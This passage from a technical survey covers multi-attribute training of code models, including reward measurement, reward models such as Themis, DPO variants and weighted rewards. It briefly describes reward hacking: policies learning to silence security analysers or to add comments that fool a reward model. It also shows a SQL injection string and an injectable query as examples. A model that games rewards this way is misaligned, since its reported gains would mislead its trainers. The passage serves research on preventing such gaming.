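where rank 1 is the fastest and $n_t$ counts the human solutions plus the new program. A program that comes third out of 21 gets a percentile of 10. If its percentiles on three tests are 10, 20 and 60, its average is 30. Chambon and colleagues compared 17 ways of turning times into a ranking and chose the average percentile because it was steady across reruns and still separated fast programs from slow ones. Averaging over many tests lets stray delays partly cancel out, whereas a single time limit can turn on one unlucky run. In their simulation of short tests with fixed delays of about 100 milliseconds, time limits identified the faster of two programs only about 55% of the time.

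Percentiles require a pool of human solutions, which a contest problem has and an ordinary request such as the customer search doesn't. They also reward any way of saving time, however shallow. Chambon and colleagues compared a model trained for speed with one trained only for correctness. In 47% of the classified comparisons, a judge model attributed the speed-trained model's win to faster handling of input and output. It attributed the win to a running time that grows more slowly with input size in only 13%.

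Counting a program's machine instructions avoids most of the timing noise. But an instruction that waits for data from main memory can take a hundred times as long as an addition, and both count as one. The count can also miss work done outside the measured process. Program E seems to do very little work if the trainer counts only the instructions in the Python process, because the database removes the duplicates. In Kadam's comparisons, techniques for improving efficiency reduced running time without reducing instruction counts in about half the cases. Some of those may be real gains, perhaps from better use of memory, but a trainer who sees this pattern should repeat the timings.

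Measuring speed well takes a lot of computation. Each training problem in DMC-Optim has about 119 large tests, 119 added correctness tests and 107 original tests. Running all of them takes about 65 seconds for a program as fast as an average human solution, compared with 9 seconds for the original tests alone. The 16 programs sampled per prompt therefore need more than 17 minutes of execution, which the service has to spread over many processors.

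### Security

The simplest static analysers match patterns in the code. Bandit, which *SecureCodeRL* uses for its security reward, flags code that builds what looks like a database command from pieces of text, even if none of the pieces comes from a user.

More thorough analysers, such as CodeQL, follow untrusted data through the program, a technique called taint analysis. They rely on lists of sources, where untrusted data enters, and sinks, which are calls that become dangerous if such data reaches them. They also need a list of sanitisers, which are operations that make the data safe. Inside a web application, Program E might look like this:

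```python
name = request.args["name"]        # source: the user's text
clean = name.strip()               # removes spaces, still untrusted
query = "SELECT DISTINCT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + clean + "'"
db.execute(query)                  # sink: runs the command
```

The analyser marks `name` as untrusted. Stripping spaces doesn't make text safe, so the analyser also marks `clean` and then `query`. When marked text reaches `db.execute` as the command, the analyser reports a possible injection. If the program instead calls `db.execute("... WHERE name = ?", (clean,))`, the user's text arrives only as a value, which the rule allows.

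False alarms occur when the analyser doesn't recognise a protection. If the program first checks that `name` is on a fixed list of permitted names, nobody can inject anything, but an analyser that has no rule for the check will still report the query. Misses occur when the data passes through a library that the analyser has no rules for, or when the flaw involves no dangerous call at all. For example, if a function returns customer records without checking whether the user may see them, taint analysis has nothing to trace. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) point out that analysers mostly rely on predefined surface patterns and can't catch weaknesses that depend on other packages or on information available only when the code runs.

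Analysers are attractive as a source of reward because they need no tests and give the same answer every time. But as training makes a model's code safer, a larger share of the analyser's flags are false alarms. Suppose 20% of the model's programs are vulnerable to injection, and the analyser flags 90% of those and 10% of the safe ones. About 69% of the flagged programs are unsafe. Once training has reduced the unsafe share to 2%, that figure falls to about 16%, so most penalties fall on safe code. The model then learns to avoid whatever triggers the false alarms, which may make its code worse. An analyser also finds nothing wrong with an empty program, so its score needs to be combined with functional tests.

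An exploit test runs the program and attacks it. For the customer search, the test could store records for two customers, submit `' OR '1'='1` as the name, and fail the program if any record comes back. A successful attack proves that the weakness is real, but a different attack might still work after one fails. Kadam cites BaxBench, a benchmark that runs such attacks on live web back ends and breaks around half of each model's correct programs.

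Exploit tests take more work because someone has to write attacks for each task and set up a working application to attack. But they catch apparent security gains that aren't real. In Kadam's comparisons, security techniques reduced the number of analyser findings far more often than they increased the share of programs that were both working and secure. If there are too few exploit tests to train on, this is a good reason to keep them for the final evaluation.

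### Readability

Automatic measures of readability capture only part of it. Giving Program B's opaque variables clear names would make it easier to read without changing its cyclomatic complexity, the number of paths through the code. Linters, static analysers for style and common mistakes, find problems such as unused variables and overlong lines. A linter can check that a name follows Python's rules on capital letters, but `data2` passes whatever it contains. Both measures can be computed in a fraction of a second without running the program.

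A language model can judge whether a name fits its purpose, but Kadam notes that length tends to distort model judges' scores. This is a particular problem for readability because generated code is often longer than necessary. Judges that write out a mark also tend to give coarse scores. If a judge gives every program in a group seven out of ten, that group provides no training signal for GRPO.

These measures often disagree, even when models are not revising their code to satisfy an analyser. When Kadam added instructions about quality to the prompt, analysers found more issues in the code, but complexity and the judges' scores hardly changed. A trainer who looked at only one measure could draw the wrong conclusion.

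Human ratings are the natural standard because readability depends on the reader, but Mokhova and colleagues' experts often disagreed too, so each comparison needs several ratings. Having people rate programs during training is also impractical. At one minute per program, rating every program once in a run like the one above would take between 5,300 and 8,000 hours. Human judgements are more useful for training a reward model, which can then score programs quickly, and for checking the results.

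### Themis: learning to score five criteria

Paul and colleagues built Themis to provide reward models for code correctness, speed, memory use, readability (together with maintainability) and security. It covers C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. The project consists of a benchmark of about 8,900 preference pairs, a training set of more than 350,000 pairs, and six reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

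Many of the pairs come from changes that programmers made to public code on GitHub. The procedure is:

1. Find changes to a single file in openly licensed projects.
2. Use search terms and trained classifiers to pick out changes aimed at one of the five criteria.
3. Keep changes that the project merged and didn't later reverse.
4. Ask several language models whether each change has a single clear purpose, and discard those that don't.
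5. Have a language model write a request that the code could be answering, and mark the newer version as better.

Other training pairs come from contest submissions with known correctness, running time or memory use, and from model-written answers that Paul and colleagues added bugs to.

Labels from code changes are realistic and easy to collect, but they record what a programmer intended and a project accepted, which doesn't guarantee that the new version is better. Qi and colleagues found that some accepted speed fixes by coding agents brought no significant speedup, and human programmers can make the same mistake. Contest pairs with measured running times avoid this problem, but they represent a much narrower kind of code.

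Paul and colleagues tested 45 existing reward models on the benchmark and concluded that they were largely unusable for anything except correctness, often doing no better than guessing. This is true of some of the models, but others did considerably better. The table shows the percentage of pairs that several models ranked correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
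|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-32B | 74 | 58 | 40 | 46 | 50 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 87 | 65 | 72 | 75 | 75 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 88 | 67 | 77 | 75 | 78 |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77 | 80 | 87 | 79 | 88 |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94 | 85 | 95 | 88 | 95 |

The models were weakest on speed, where no earlier model exceeded 67% and the largest Themis model had its lowest score. This is understandable, because a reward model has to predict running time from the code alone. The comparison somewhat favours Themis, since its training pairs came from many of the same kinds of source as the benchmark, although its GitHub changes came from different projects and earlier dates.

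### Stating the criterion in words

A reward model that scores several attributes can run into contradictory labels. In the customer search, A is better than C on speed and C is better than A on readability. If both labels enter the training set without an explanation, and $\Delta$ is A's reward minus C's, the Bradley–Terry loss for the two together is

$$-\log \sigma(\Delta) - \log \sigma(-\Delta),$$

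which is smallest at $\Delta = 0$. The model learns to give A and C the same reward, and both pieces of information are lost.

Themis avoids this by adding a description of the criterion, $c$, to the input, so that the reward becomes $r(c, x, y)$. The model can then give A the higher reward when the text asks about speed and C the higher reward when it asks about readability. During training, 65% of the pairs came with one criterion, 20% with a text listing all five and 15% with no criterion. For a preferred program $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the full loss is

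$$-\log \sigma\big(r(c,x,y_w) - r(c,x,y_l)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log p(y_w \mid c,x) \;+\; \mu\,\big(r(c,x,y_w) + r(c,x,y_l)\big)^2.$$

The $\lambda$ term preserves the model's ability to write the preferred program, which helps it retain what it learned about code before this training. The $\mu$ term keeps the rewards centred near zero.

Paul and colleagues trained several versions of the 8-billion-parameter model to see which choices mattered. The table again gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

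| Criterion tested | Trained on this criterion only | Trained on all five, no criterion text | Trained on all five, with criterion text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 90.3 | 90.6 | 91.8 |
| Speed | 82.7 | 80.8 | 83.7 |
| Memory | 83.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| Readability | 71.1 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Security | 87.3 | 91.9 | 93.3 |

Speed shows the clearest sign of interference from the other criteria. Mixed training without the text lowered accuracy on speed by about two points, and adding the text more than recovered the loss. On the other four criteria, mixed training helped even without the text. Some of that benefit may come from having more pairs, since each single-criterion model was trained on only part of the data.

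The reward model was most accurate when the text named only the criterion being scored. Average accuracy was 89.8% with the right criterion named, 88.2% with all five listed, and 87.9% for a version trained without any text. Scoring a program on speed, readability and security therefore takes three passes through the model. Training five separate models and merging their parameters gave only 77.1%. Paul and colleagues suggest this was because the separate models had learned rewards on very different scales.

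These results are limited evidence about real conflicts between attributes. A model with no criterion text still ranked 87.9% of the pairs correctly, so most pairs can be decided without knowing which attribute matters, either because one program is better in general or because the request contains a hint. A harder test would use pairs such as A and C and ask for both answers.

### Why pairwise accuracy is not enough

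A reward model with high accuracy on pairs can still be unsafe to train against, because training requires it to compare many programs that the policy has just written, and it may compare them badly. Paul and colleagues had reward models rank 40 solutions to each of a set of contest problems, then compared the rankings with test results. Athene-RM-70B was the best earlier model on pairs, with an average of 81%, but its rankings of C++ programs were almost uncorrelated with correctness (−0.06). Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward averaged 78% on pairs but had a correlation of 0.26. Themis-RM-32B reached 0.51.

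Pairwise accuracy counts every mistake equally. Preferring a slightly slower program on speed is a small error, while preferring a vulnerable program on security could expose a customer database. Pairwise accuracy also covers only the programs in the benchmark. Suppose a reward model gives high security scores to any code with the comment "input validated". If almost no benchmark program has that comment, the flaw barely affects accuracy, but a policy in training can learn to add the comment everywhere.

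Tests with deliberately misleading programs give some idea of this risk. Paul and colleagues used pairs of correct and incorrect programs altered with tricks known to fool judges. Themis-RM-32B chose the correct program in 81% to 83% of pairs, depending on the language. The smallest Themis model scored between 50% and 53%, down from 79% on the ordinary benchmark. These tests covered only correctness, and a trainer would need similar ones for readability and security. The most direct check is to train a policy against the reward model for a while and see whether an independent measure also improves.

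### Keeping one measure back

Kadam recommends reporting gains on measures independent of the signal a technique uses. In practice, this means choosing two measures with different weaknesses for each attribute before training starts, and never using the second to train the model or choose between versions of it.

| Attribute | Measure for training | Measure held back for testing | What the second measure can catch |
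|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Hidden test suite | New tests from a different source | Programs that pass only because the training tests are weak |
| Speed | Average percentile on large inputs, timed on isolated machines | Instruction counts, and running time on new workloads | Timing noise and tricks that suit only the training inputs |
| Readability | Reward model with readability stated as the criterion | Blind comparisons by several programmers | Padding and comments that please the reward model |
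| Security | Static analyser, for programs that pass the tests | Exploit tests and expert review | Flaws outside the analyser's rules, and fixes that only silence it |

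## Training on preference pairs that disagree

A trainer who has scored a model's programs can turn the scores into preference pairs and train the model on them with DPO. Each pair needs a winner, so the trainer must decide what to do with pairs such as A and C from the customer search, where A is faster and C is easier to read.

### Building pairs from measurements

The usual procedure is to sample many programs for each prompt, run the tests, discard the failures and pair programs that differ clearly on one attribute. *SkelDPO* (Yu, 2026) built speed pairs from APPS this way. It ran each program 50 times and used the timing only if the standard deviation was below 1% of the mean. For problems with at least ten correct solutions, it labelled the five fastest as efficient and the five slowest as inefficient. The wide gap makes timing noise unlikely to determine the label.

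Yin and colleagues also paired extremes, starting from 120,833 correct solutions. They measured efficiency by instruction count, simplicity by cyclomatic complexity and conciseness by length in tokens. Because contest problems rarely involve security, the team inserted vulnerabilities into working solutions and paired each vulnerable version with a safe one. The two programs should differ little apart from the vulnerability.

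Two programs at opposite extremes on one objective can also differ on all the others. Of the five customer-search programs, E is the fastest and D the slowest, so a speed pair would mark E as better and encourage the model to write injectable queries like E's. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026) analyses pairs in which the preferred output does worse on a separate score, and calls the damage that DPO can then do to that score "constraint drift". Discarding insecure programs along with incorrect ones removes E and makes A the winner over D. But A is also less readable than D, so training on this pair still rewards lower readability as well as speed.

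Sometimes the trainer can't run the code because it is a fragment or needs special hardware. For such cases, *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CodeFavor, a model that takes a request, two programs and a criterion, and picks the program that better meets the criterion. Some of its 62,236 training pairs came from changes to public code, after a language model had discarded trivial changes and rewritten the old and new versions to emphasise the difference. The rest came from a strong model that reviewed a weaker model's code and rewrote it if it found a significant fault. Every pair appeared in both orders so that CodeFavor would not learn to prefer a program because of its position.

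Liu and colleagues also asked 18 developers to label pairs by hand. Each label took 7.8 minutes on average. With three developers per pair, 15% to 40% of the pairs remained unsolved, depending on the attribute. The developers tended to be more accurate than models on correctness but less accurate on speed and security, which are hard to judge by reading code. A timer or an exploit test, when available, is therefore a better source of labels for these two attributes.

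### Options when attributes disagree

Without E, the customer search has four programs and six possible pairs. The faster program is also the more readable one in only two pairs, B over D and C over D. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) defines the preference-pair conflict rate as the share of pairs with opposing labels, which is 67% here. A trainer can compute this rate from existing scores before training.

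| Option | Label for A and C | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | None | A appears in none of the remaining pairs |
| Label by a weighted score | A if speed has more weight, C if readability has more | B loses to A or C whatever the weights |
| Keep one label per attribute | Both A over C and C over A | The labels partly cancel |
| State a priority in the prompt | A if the prompt asks for speed, C if it asks for readability | Someone must state the priority |

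Whether to drop conflicting pairs depends partly on how many there are. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, trained chat models on equal-sized datasets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. More conflict led to worse trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness, and at 90% one method did little better than no preference training. However, the models trained with fewer conflicts covered a narrower range of trade-offs. Dropping every conflicting pair would also have removed 54% of one dataset.

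*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reports that conflicting pairs can be useful if the trainer chooses them well. Its method selects the pairs expected to teach the model most about each objective, and 29% to 80% of the selected pairs conflicted, depending on the dataset. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Li and colleagues didn't select conflicting pairs for their usefulness. Both experiments used chat data, and the results may differ for code.

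Labelling pairs by a weighted score gives each pair one consistent label, but the label doesn't record how far apart the scores are. With a weight of 0.51 on speed, A scores 0.632 and C scores 0.619, so A is preferred, just as it would be with a weight of 0.9. No weighted sum ranks B, the compromise, first, so the labels never favour it over both A and C.

Stating the priority in the prompt removes the contradiction, because the two labels then belong to different prompts. CodeFavor and Themis include the priority when scoring programs. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) includes it when training the policy, using supervised training on two opposite answers to the same request, each with its own preference in the input. This produces a preference-conditioned model, whose trade-off a user can change after training.

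Another approach, from Li and colleagues, is to find a response that beats both members of the pair on every attribute. For A and B, the safe `SELECT DISTINCT` query described earlier would qualify if it matched E's speed and readability. The trainer can then prefer it to both A and B without conflict. The model writes candidates, reviews and revises them, and keeps those that score above both originals on its own estimated rewards. Tests and timers could do much of the checking for code. The method works when the conflict comes from the model's limited ability, but it doesn't help with A and C unless someone can write a program that is faster than A and more readable than C.

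### What DPO learns from contradictory labels

Suppose the trainer keeps both labels, giving weight $w$ to A over C and $1-w$ to C over A. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, used this approach as a baseline under the name DPO loss weighting. Let $m = \beta \log q(A) - \beta \log q(C)$ be the DPO margin, where $q$ is again the factor by which training has changed a program's probability. The loss for the pair is

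$$L(m) = -w\log\sigma(m) - (1-w)\log\sigma(-m).$$

Since $\sigma(-m) = 1 - \sigma(m)$, the derivative simplifies to

$$\frac{dL}{dm} = \sigma(m) - w.$$

The loss is therefore lowest when $\sigma(m) = w$, or $m = \log\frac{w}{1-w}$. With $w = 0.5$ the best margin is 0, which is where DPO starts, so the two labels cancel and the model learns nothing from the pair. With $w = 0.7$ the best margin is about 0.85. The loss at that margin is still 0.61, so training hasn't necessarily failed if the loss stops falling at that level.

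The two labels' losses pull the margin in opposite directions, but the strength of each pull depends on the margin, so they balance at a finite value. Li and colleagues describe the losses as exact opposites, which is too strong. If they were, any weight above 0.5 would push the margin up forever.

The weight is also not the share of prompts for which the trained model will write A. It is the implied probability that a judge prefers A, and $\beta$ determines what that means for the model's output. At the minimum, training has multiplied the odds of A against C by

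$$\left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For $w = 0.7$ and $\beta = 1$, this factor is 2.3. For $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, it is about 4,800, so a model that was equally likely to write either program before training would almost never write C afterwards. Lowering $w$ to 0.6 reduces the factor to 58, and at 0.5 it is 1. Training usually stops before reaching the minimum, but small changes in $w$ are still likely to have large effects.

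None of this trains the model to write B, which is in neither pair. B's probability may change as a side effect, but the loss doesn't reward a compromise. To encourage B, the trainer needs pairs in which B is preferred, which it can get, for example, by scoring each program by the lower of its speed and readability scores. B then scores 0.55, and A and C each score 0.30.

*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports a similar imbalance in real training. DPO on a mix of majority and minority preferences increased the margins for the majority's labels, while the margins for the minority's labels stayed negative and kept falling.

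Contradictions can also arise when each pair has only one label. If the speed pairs and the readability pairs come from different prompts, the model may learn to write dense code from the speed pairs and small, well-named functions from the readability pairs. Which style it uses on a new prompt then depends on how many pairs of each kind there were, how large the differences were and which prompts the new one resembles. The relative weight of speed and readability is much harder to control in this case because the trainer never set it explicitly.

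### MODPO

Zhou and colleagues' own method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), was an early attempt to give DPO a proper weighted objective. It uses preference pairs for one attribute and a reward model for the other. In the customer search example, the pairs could be about speed, while the reward model $r_r$ scores readability.

Let the combined reward be $w_s r_s + w_r r_r$, with weights that add up to 1. DPO's derivation implies that, for the best policy, the difference in combined reward between A and C equals the margin $m$. Solving for the difference in speed reward and putting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss for a pair in which A is faster:

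$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w_s}\Big[m - w_r\big(r_r(A) - r_r(C)\big)\Big]\right).$$

The term with $w_r$ changes how strongly each pair affects the model. If the weights are equal and the readability scores in the table are used as rewards, A's readability reward is 0.65 lower than C's. At the start of training, this makes the push towards preferring A about 30% weaker than if the two were equally readable. For C over D, where the faster program is also much more readable, the push is about 22% stronger.

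In tests on chat safety and long answers to questions, Zhou and colleagues found that MODPO matched or beat reinforcement learning with weighted rewards while using about a third of the computation. However, MODPO trains a separate model for each set of weights.

Measured labels cause a problem that the derivation doesn't cover. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge sometimes prefers the slower program, but less often as the speed gap grows. A good timer always measures A as faster than C, so the loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, and the readability term slows the push towards A but never stops it. The trainer can avoid this by replacing the label with a probability based on the gap between the two speed scores. If that probability is $\sigma(0.65)$, for example, the best margin with equal weights is $0.5 \times 0.65 - 0.5 \times 0.65 = 0$, as it should be.

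MODPO combines the attributes in one loss, whereas Chen and colleagues use a Pareto method that keeps a DPO loss for each attribute and adjusts the gradients when they conflict.

### PrefGen: correctness, cost and security

*A Preference-Driven Methodology for High-Quality Solidity Code Generation* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applied DPO to three attributes of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Every operation uses "gas", which the user pays for, so inefficient code costs the user money. Nobody can alter a contract after deployment, so a security flaw is hard to repair.

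PrefGen begins with supervised fine-tuning. For the preference data, 16 models generated 104,640 functions, of which 12,096 passed all their tests. The final dataset had 6,520 pairs for correctness, 533 for gas and 533 for security. The three groups shared no problems, so no pair has contradictory labels, but the groups could still teach conflicting habits. Correctness has about twelve times as many pairs as either of the other attributes, which in effect gives it more weight in training.

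PrefGen adds two terms to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\big(\alpha R_g + \beta' R_v\big).$$

Here $R_g$ is the gas used by the rejected program minus the gas used by the preferred one. $R_v$ is 1 if only the preferred program is secure, −1 if only the rejected one is, and 0 otherwise. Both terms are stored measurements of programs written before training, so their gradient with respect to the model's parameters is zero. As written, they change the reported loss without affecting what the model learns, although they appear to reward secure code that uses little gas.

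The table shows the share of problems for which at least one of five programs met each standard. Training started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. To meet the gas standard, a program must pass the tests and use less gas than the reference solution.

| Training | Correct (%) | Low gas (%) | Secure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 0.0 | 11.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.3 | 19.8 | 42.7 |
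| DPO | 25.0 | 6.7 | 17.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 55.7 | 37.5 | 48.7 |
| PrefGen | 66.7 | 58.9 | 62.5 |

If the software follows the published formula, PrefGen's lead must come from something other than the extra terms. One likely cause is the training data. The DPO baselines trained on gas pairs first and security pairs afterwards, while PrefGen trained on a mix of gas, security and correctness pairs. Training on one attribute after another can make the model forget what it learned earlier.

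The size of PrefGen's lead is also uncertain. In a separate experiment on the amount of training data, PrefGen with the full dataset scored 55.7% for correctness, 37.5% for gas and 30.5% for security. All three scores are well below its main results, and the correctness and gas scores are the same as those for fine-tuning followed by DPO in the main comparison. PrefGen is good evidence that pairs for several attributes can improve a model together, but weak evidence that its loss function helps.

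### Imitating good programs or comparing them with bad ones

In PrefGen, supervised fine-tuning improved the model much more than DPO alone did. Yin and colleagues tested whether the better training method depends on the attribute. Extending their argument about correctness and efficiency, they expected fine-tuning to be enough for correctness, security and code smells, and DPO after fine-tuning to help with efficiency, complexity and conciseness.

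They also proposed a combination called Adaptive Preference Optimization, or APO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO}} = a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-a)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

The second loss is the supervised fine-tuning loss, and $a$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred program's tokens. If $a$ is 0.3, the fine-tuning loss gets 70% of the weight. As the model becomes more likely to write the preferred program, the weight shifts to the DPO loss.

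These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, in percent. Correctness is the share of problems solved by at least one of five programs. Security is the share of programs judged secure on a separate benchmark. The other rows give the share of correct programs that met the standard.

| Attribute | Original | Fine-tuning | DPO | Fine-tuning, then DPO | APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 20.8 | 27.0 | 25.4 | 25.8 | 24.8 |
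| Security | 70.2 | 86.8 | 71.9 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| No code smells | 82.1 | 94.8 | 84.9 | 94.7 | 96.4 |
| Efficiency | 80.8 | 84.5 | 78.0 | 85.9 | 90.8 |
| Low complexity | 30.0 | 96.2 | 63.2 | 97.6 | 99.4 |
| Conciseness | 43.3 | 94.9 | 49.7 | 97.7 | 97.1 |

Fine-tuning provides most of the improvement on every attribute except efficiency, where APO adds more. APO did not beat fine-tuning on correctness for any of the six models tested, although it tied twice. Percentages calculated only over correct programs can also be misleading. APO raised the share of correct programs that had no code smells, but the share of problems with at least one correct, smell-free program fell from 23.6% to 20.0%.

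APO combines two ways of learning one attribute. It doesn't combine attributes, because each row of the table comes from a separate training set. The experiment therefore can't show whether training for conciseness made the model's code less readable, which could happen when the shortest program is always preferred. Such preference pairs might favour code like Program A, a single dense statement.

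*Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (Sivapiran and Uddin, 2026) compares DPO with BoNBoN on five models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. BoNBoN trains a model to imitate best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a scorer keeps the best. It fine-tunes the model on the best answer and also uses a comparison between the best and worst answers. The pairs for functional correctness contrasted a program that passed its tests with one that failed. Separate data covered readability, style, complexity, explanation and following instructions.

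The results varied widely between models, even among instruction-tuned versions. DPO raised Llama-3-8B's average quality score from 5.42 to 6.53 out of 10, left Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's almost unchanged and lowered CodeLlama-7B's from 0.60 to 0.44. When the goal was correctness, DPO reduced the share of HumanEval problems that Llama-3-8B solved at the first attempt from 61.0% to 56.1%, a drop of eight problems out of 164.

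Some of the large percentage gains that Sivapiran and Uddin report are small in absolute terms. The quality score for the version of CodeLlama-7B without instruction training improved by 75%, but only from 0.48 to 0.84 out of 10. They advise starting with quality attributes because those improved more consistently than correctness. That advice relies on GPT-3.5 as the judge, and its agreement with a human annotator was only moderate when scores had to be within two points of each other, and weaker within one point. Sivapiran and Uddin don't report how training for quality affected correctness, or the reverse, so the study provides little evidence about conflicts between the two.

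### Confining the update to the relevant tokens

A secure program and an insecure one may differ in only a few tokens. These two calls are a safe version of E's query and the original:

```python
db.execute("SELECT DISTINCT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
db.execute("SELECT DISTINCT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

Up to the question mark, the text is identical and its effects on the DPO margin cancel. Any code after the query would follow different text in each program, so its probabilities would affect the margin even though it has nothing to do with the flaw. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) introduces localised preference optimisation, or LPO, to avoid this. It compares the two programs and marks the tokens that differ, $M^+$ in the secure program $y^+$ and $M^-$ in the insecure program $y^-$. Only those tokens enter the preference margin:

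$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\sum_{t \in M^+}\log \pi_\theta(y^+_t) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\sum_{t \in M^-}\log \pi_\theta(y^-_t).$$

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPO}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - \gamma) - \alpha\sum_{t \notin M^+}\log \pi_\theta(y^+_t).$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the gap that the margin should exceed. The last term is ordinary fine-tuning on the rest of the secure program, which preserves the model's general coding ability. Without it, models tended to write code that was incoherent or wouldn't parse, which an analyser can wrongly classify as secure.

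GPT-4o generated the training data by writing an insecure program, a secure one and an explanation for each of 9,987 Python tasks. Of the supposedly secure programs, 37.4% had a security issue. GPT-4o then revised its code using reports from CodeQL and Bandit. One round of revision reduced the share with issues to 12.7%, and three rounds reduced it to 9.4%.

For Starcoder2-7B, LPO reduced insecure code far more than fine-tuning or DPO did on the same data:

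| Training | Programs with a security issue (%) | Coding problems solved at the first attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 31.6 | 38.2 |
| DPO | 31.8 | 38.4 |
| LPO | 11.4 | 38.9 |
| LPO without the fine-tuning term | 8.0 | 27.4 |
| LPO on data revised three times | 12.2 | 36.5 |

Without the fine-tuning term, the model wrote fewer insecure programs but solved far fewer problems, which shows a conflict between security and correctness. In the last row, extra rounds of repair removed some remaining issues from the training data but also produced over-engineered code, and the model trained on it did slightly worse on both measures. Trained models sometimes over-engineered their code too, adding unnecessary error handling or replacing simple functions with wrappers. A trainer who wants readable code should therefore check the secure half of each pair for readability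 before training on it.

LPO didn't avoid the conflict for every model. On Mistral-7B, it cut the share of insecure programs from 27.4% after fine-tuning to 14.7%, but the share of problems solved fell from 37.1% to 28.7%. CodeQL and Bandit supplied both the feedback on the training data and the final security scores, so some of the security improvement may come from learning to satisfy those two tools.

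Localisation is harder for speed, because switching to a faster algorithm may change the whole program. Yu looks for tokens that a problem's fast solutions share, replaces everything else with a placeholder and does the same for the slow solutions. Yu then uses DPO to train on pairs of these skeletons, with a weight of 0.2, and pairs of complete programs, with a weight of 0.8. On Mercury, a benchmark of 256 programming tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 63.3% of problems after this training, compared with 59.3% after CodeDPO, which uses only complete programs. The speed score was also higher, at 45.0 compared with 43.7, but it depends partly on correctness, so part of the gain may come from solving more problems.

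In one of Yu's examples, the task is to find the extra letter in a shuffled copy of a string. The solution from CodeDPO's model searches for each letter in turn, while the one from SkelDPO's model adds up the character codes of both strings and subtracts one total from the other. The second solution is faster and fits on one line, but the reader has to work out why it is correct.

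## Combining the attributes in a weighted reward

A preference pair records which program is better but not by how much. Reinforcement learning can use the scores themselves, and the simplest way to combine several scores is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, r_i(x,y), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Training on the weighted sum works as it would with a single reward. The ratio between two weights sets how much gain in one attribute offsets a loss in the other. With weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.3 on readability, a gain of 0.1 in speed offsets a loss of 0.2 in readability.

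### The weighted sum on the example programs

Take speed and readability first, with weight $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on readability. The three secure programs on the Pareto front earn

$$R(A) = 0.30 + 0.65w, \qquad R(B) = 0.55, \qquad R(C) = 0.95 - 0.65w.$$

With equal weights, A and C both earn a reward of 0.625 and B earns 0.55. No value of $w$ ranks B first, because B beats A only if $w$ is below 0.385 and beats C only if $w$ is above 0.615. Adding security to the reward doesn't help B either, because all three programs have the same security score.

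If security has a weight of $v$ and the rest is split equally between speed and readability, A and C each have a reward of $0.625(1-v) + v$, while the injectable program E has a reward of $0.8(1-v)$. E therefore has the highest reward whenever $v$ is below about 0.149.

| Security weight | A and C | B | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.663 | 0.595 | 0.438 | 0.720 |
| 0.15 | 0.681 | 0.618 | 0.469 | 0.680 |
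| 0.25 | 0.719 | 0.663 | 0.531 | 0.600 |

A security weight just above 0.149 is still too low for training, because GRPO makes every program with an above-average reward more likely, not only the best one. At a weight of 0.15, E's advantage is +0.66, almost the same as the +0.67 for A and C. E's advantage becomes negative only when the weight exceeds about 0.204.

These thresholds depend on which other programs the model writes. If D were the only alternative, E would win at any security weight below 0.298. Security needs more than half of the total weight to guarantee that every secure program, however slow and unreadable, beats every insecure one. A gate achieves the same ranking more directly.

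### Good averages from lopsided programs

Returning A half the time and C half the time gives higher average scores than B, but each user gets only one program, which is always either hard to read or slow.

| Measure | Always B | Half A, half C |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 0.55 | 0.625 |
| Average readability | 0.55 | 0.625 |
| Average of each program's lower score | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Programs scoring at least 0.5 on both | 100% | 0% |

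A weighted sum can't reveal this problem, because its average depends only on the average of each attribute. Replacing the sum with the lower of the two scores helps, but only if the trainer takes the lower score for each program. If the trainer instead takes the lower of the policy's two average scores, the mixture gets 0.625 and still ranks above B.

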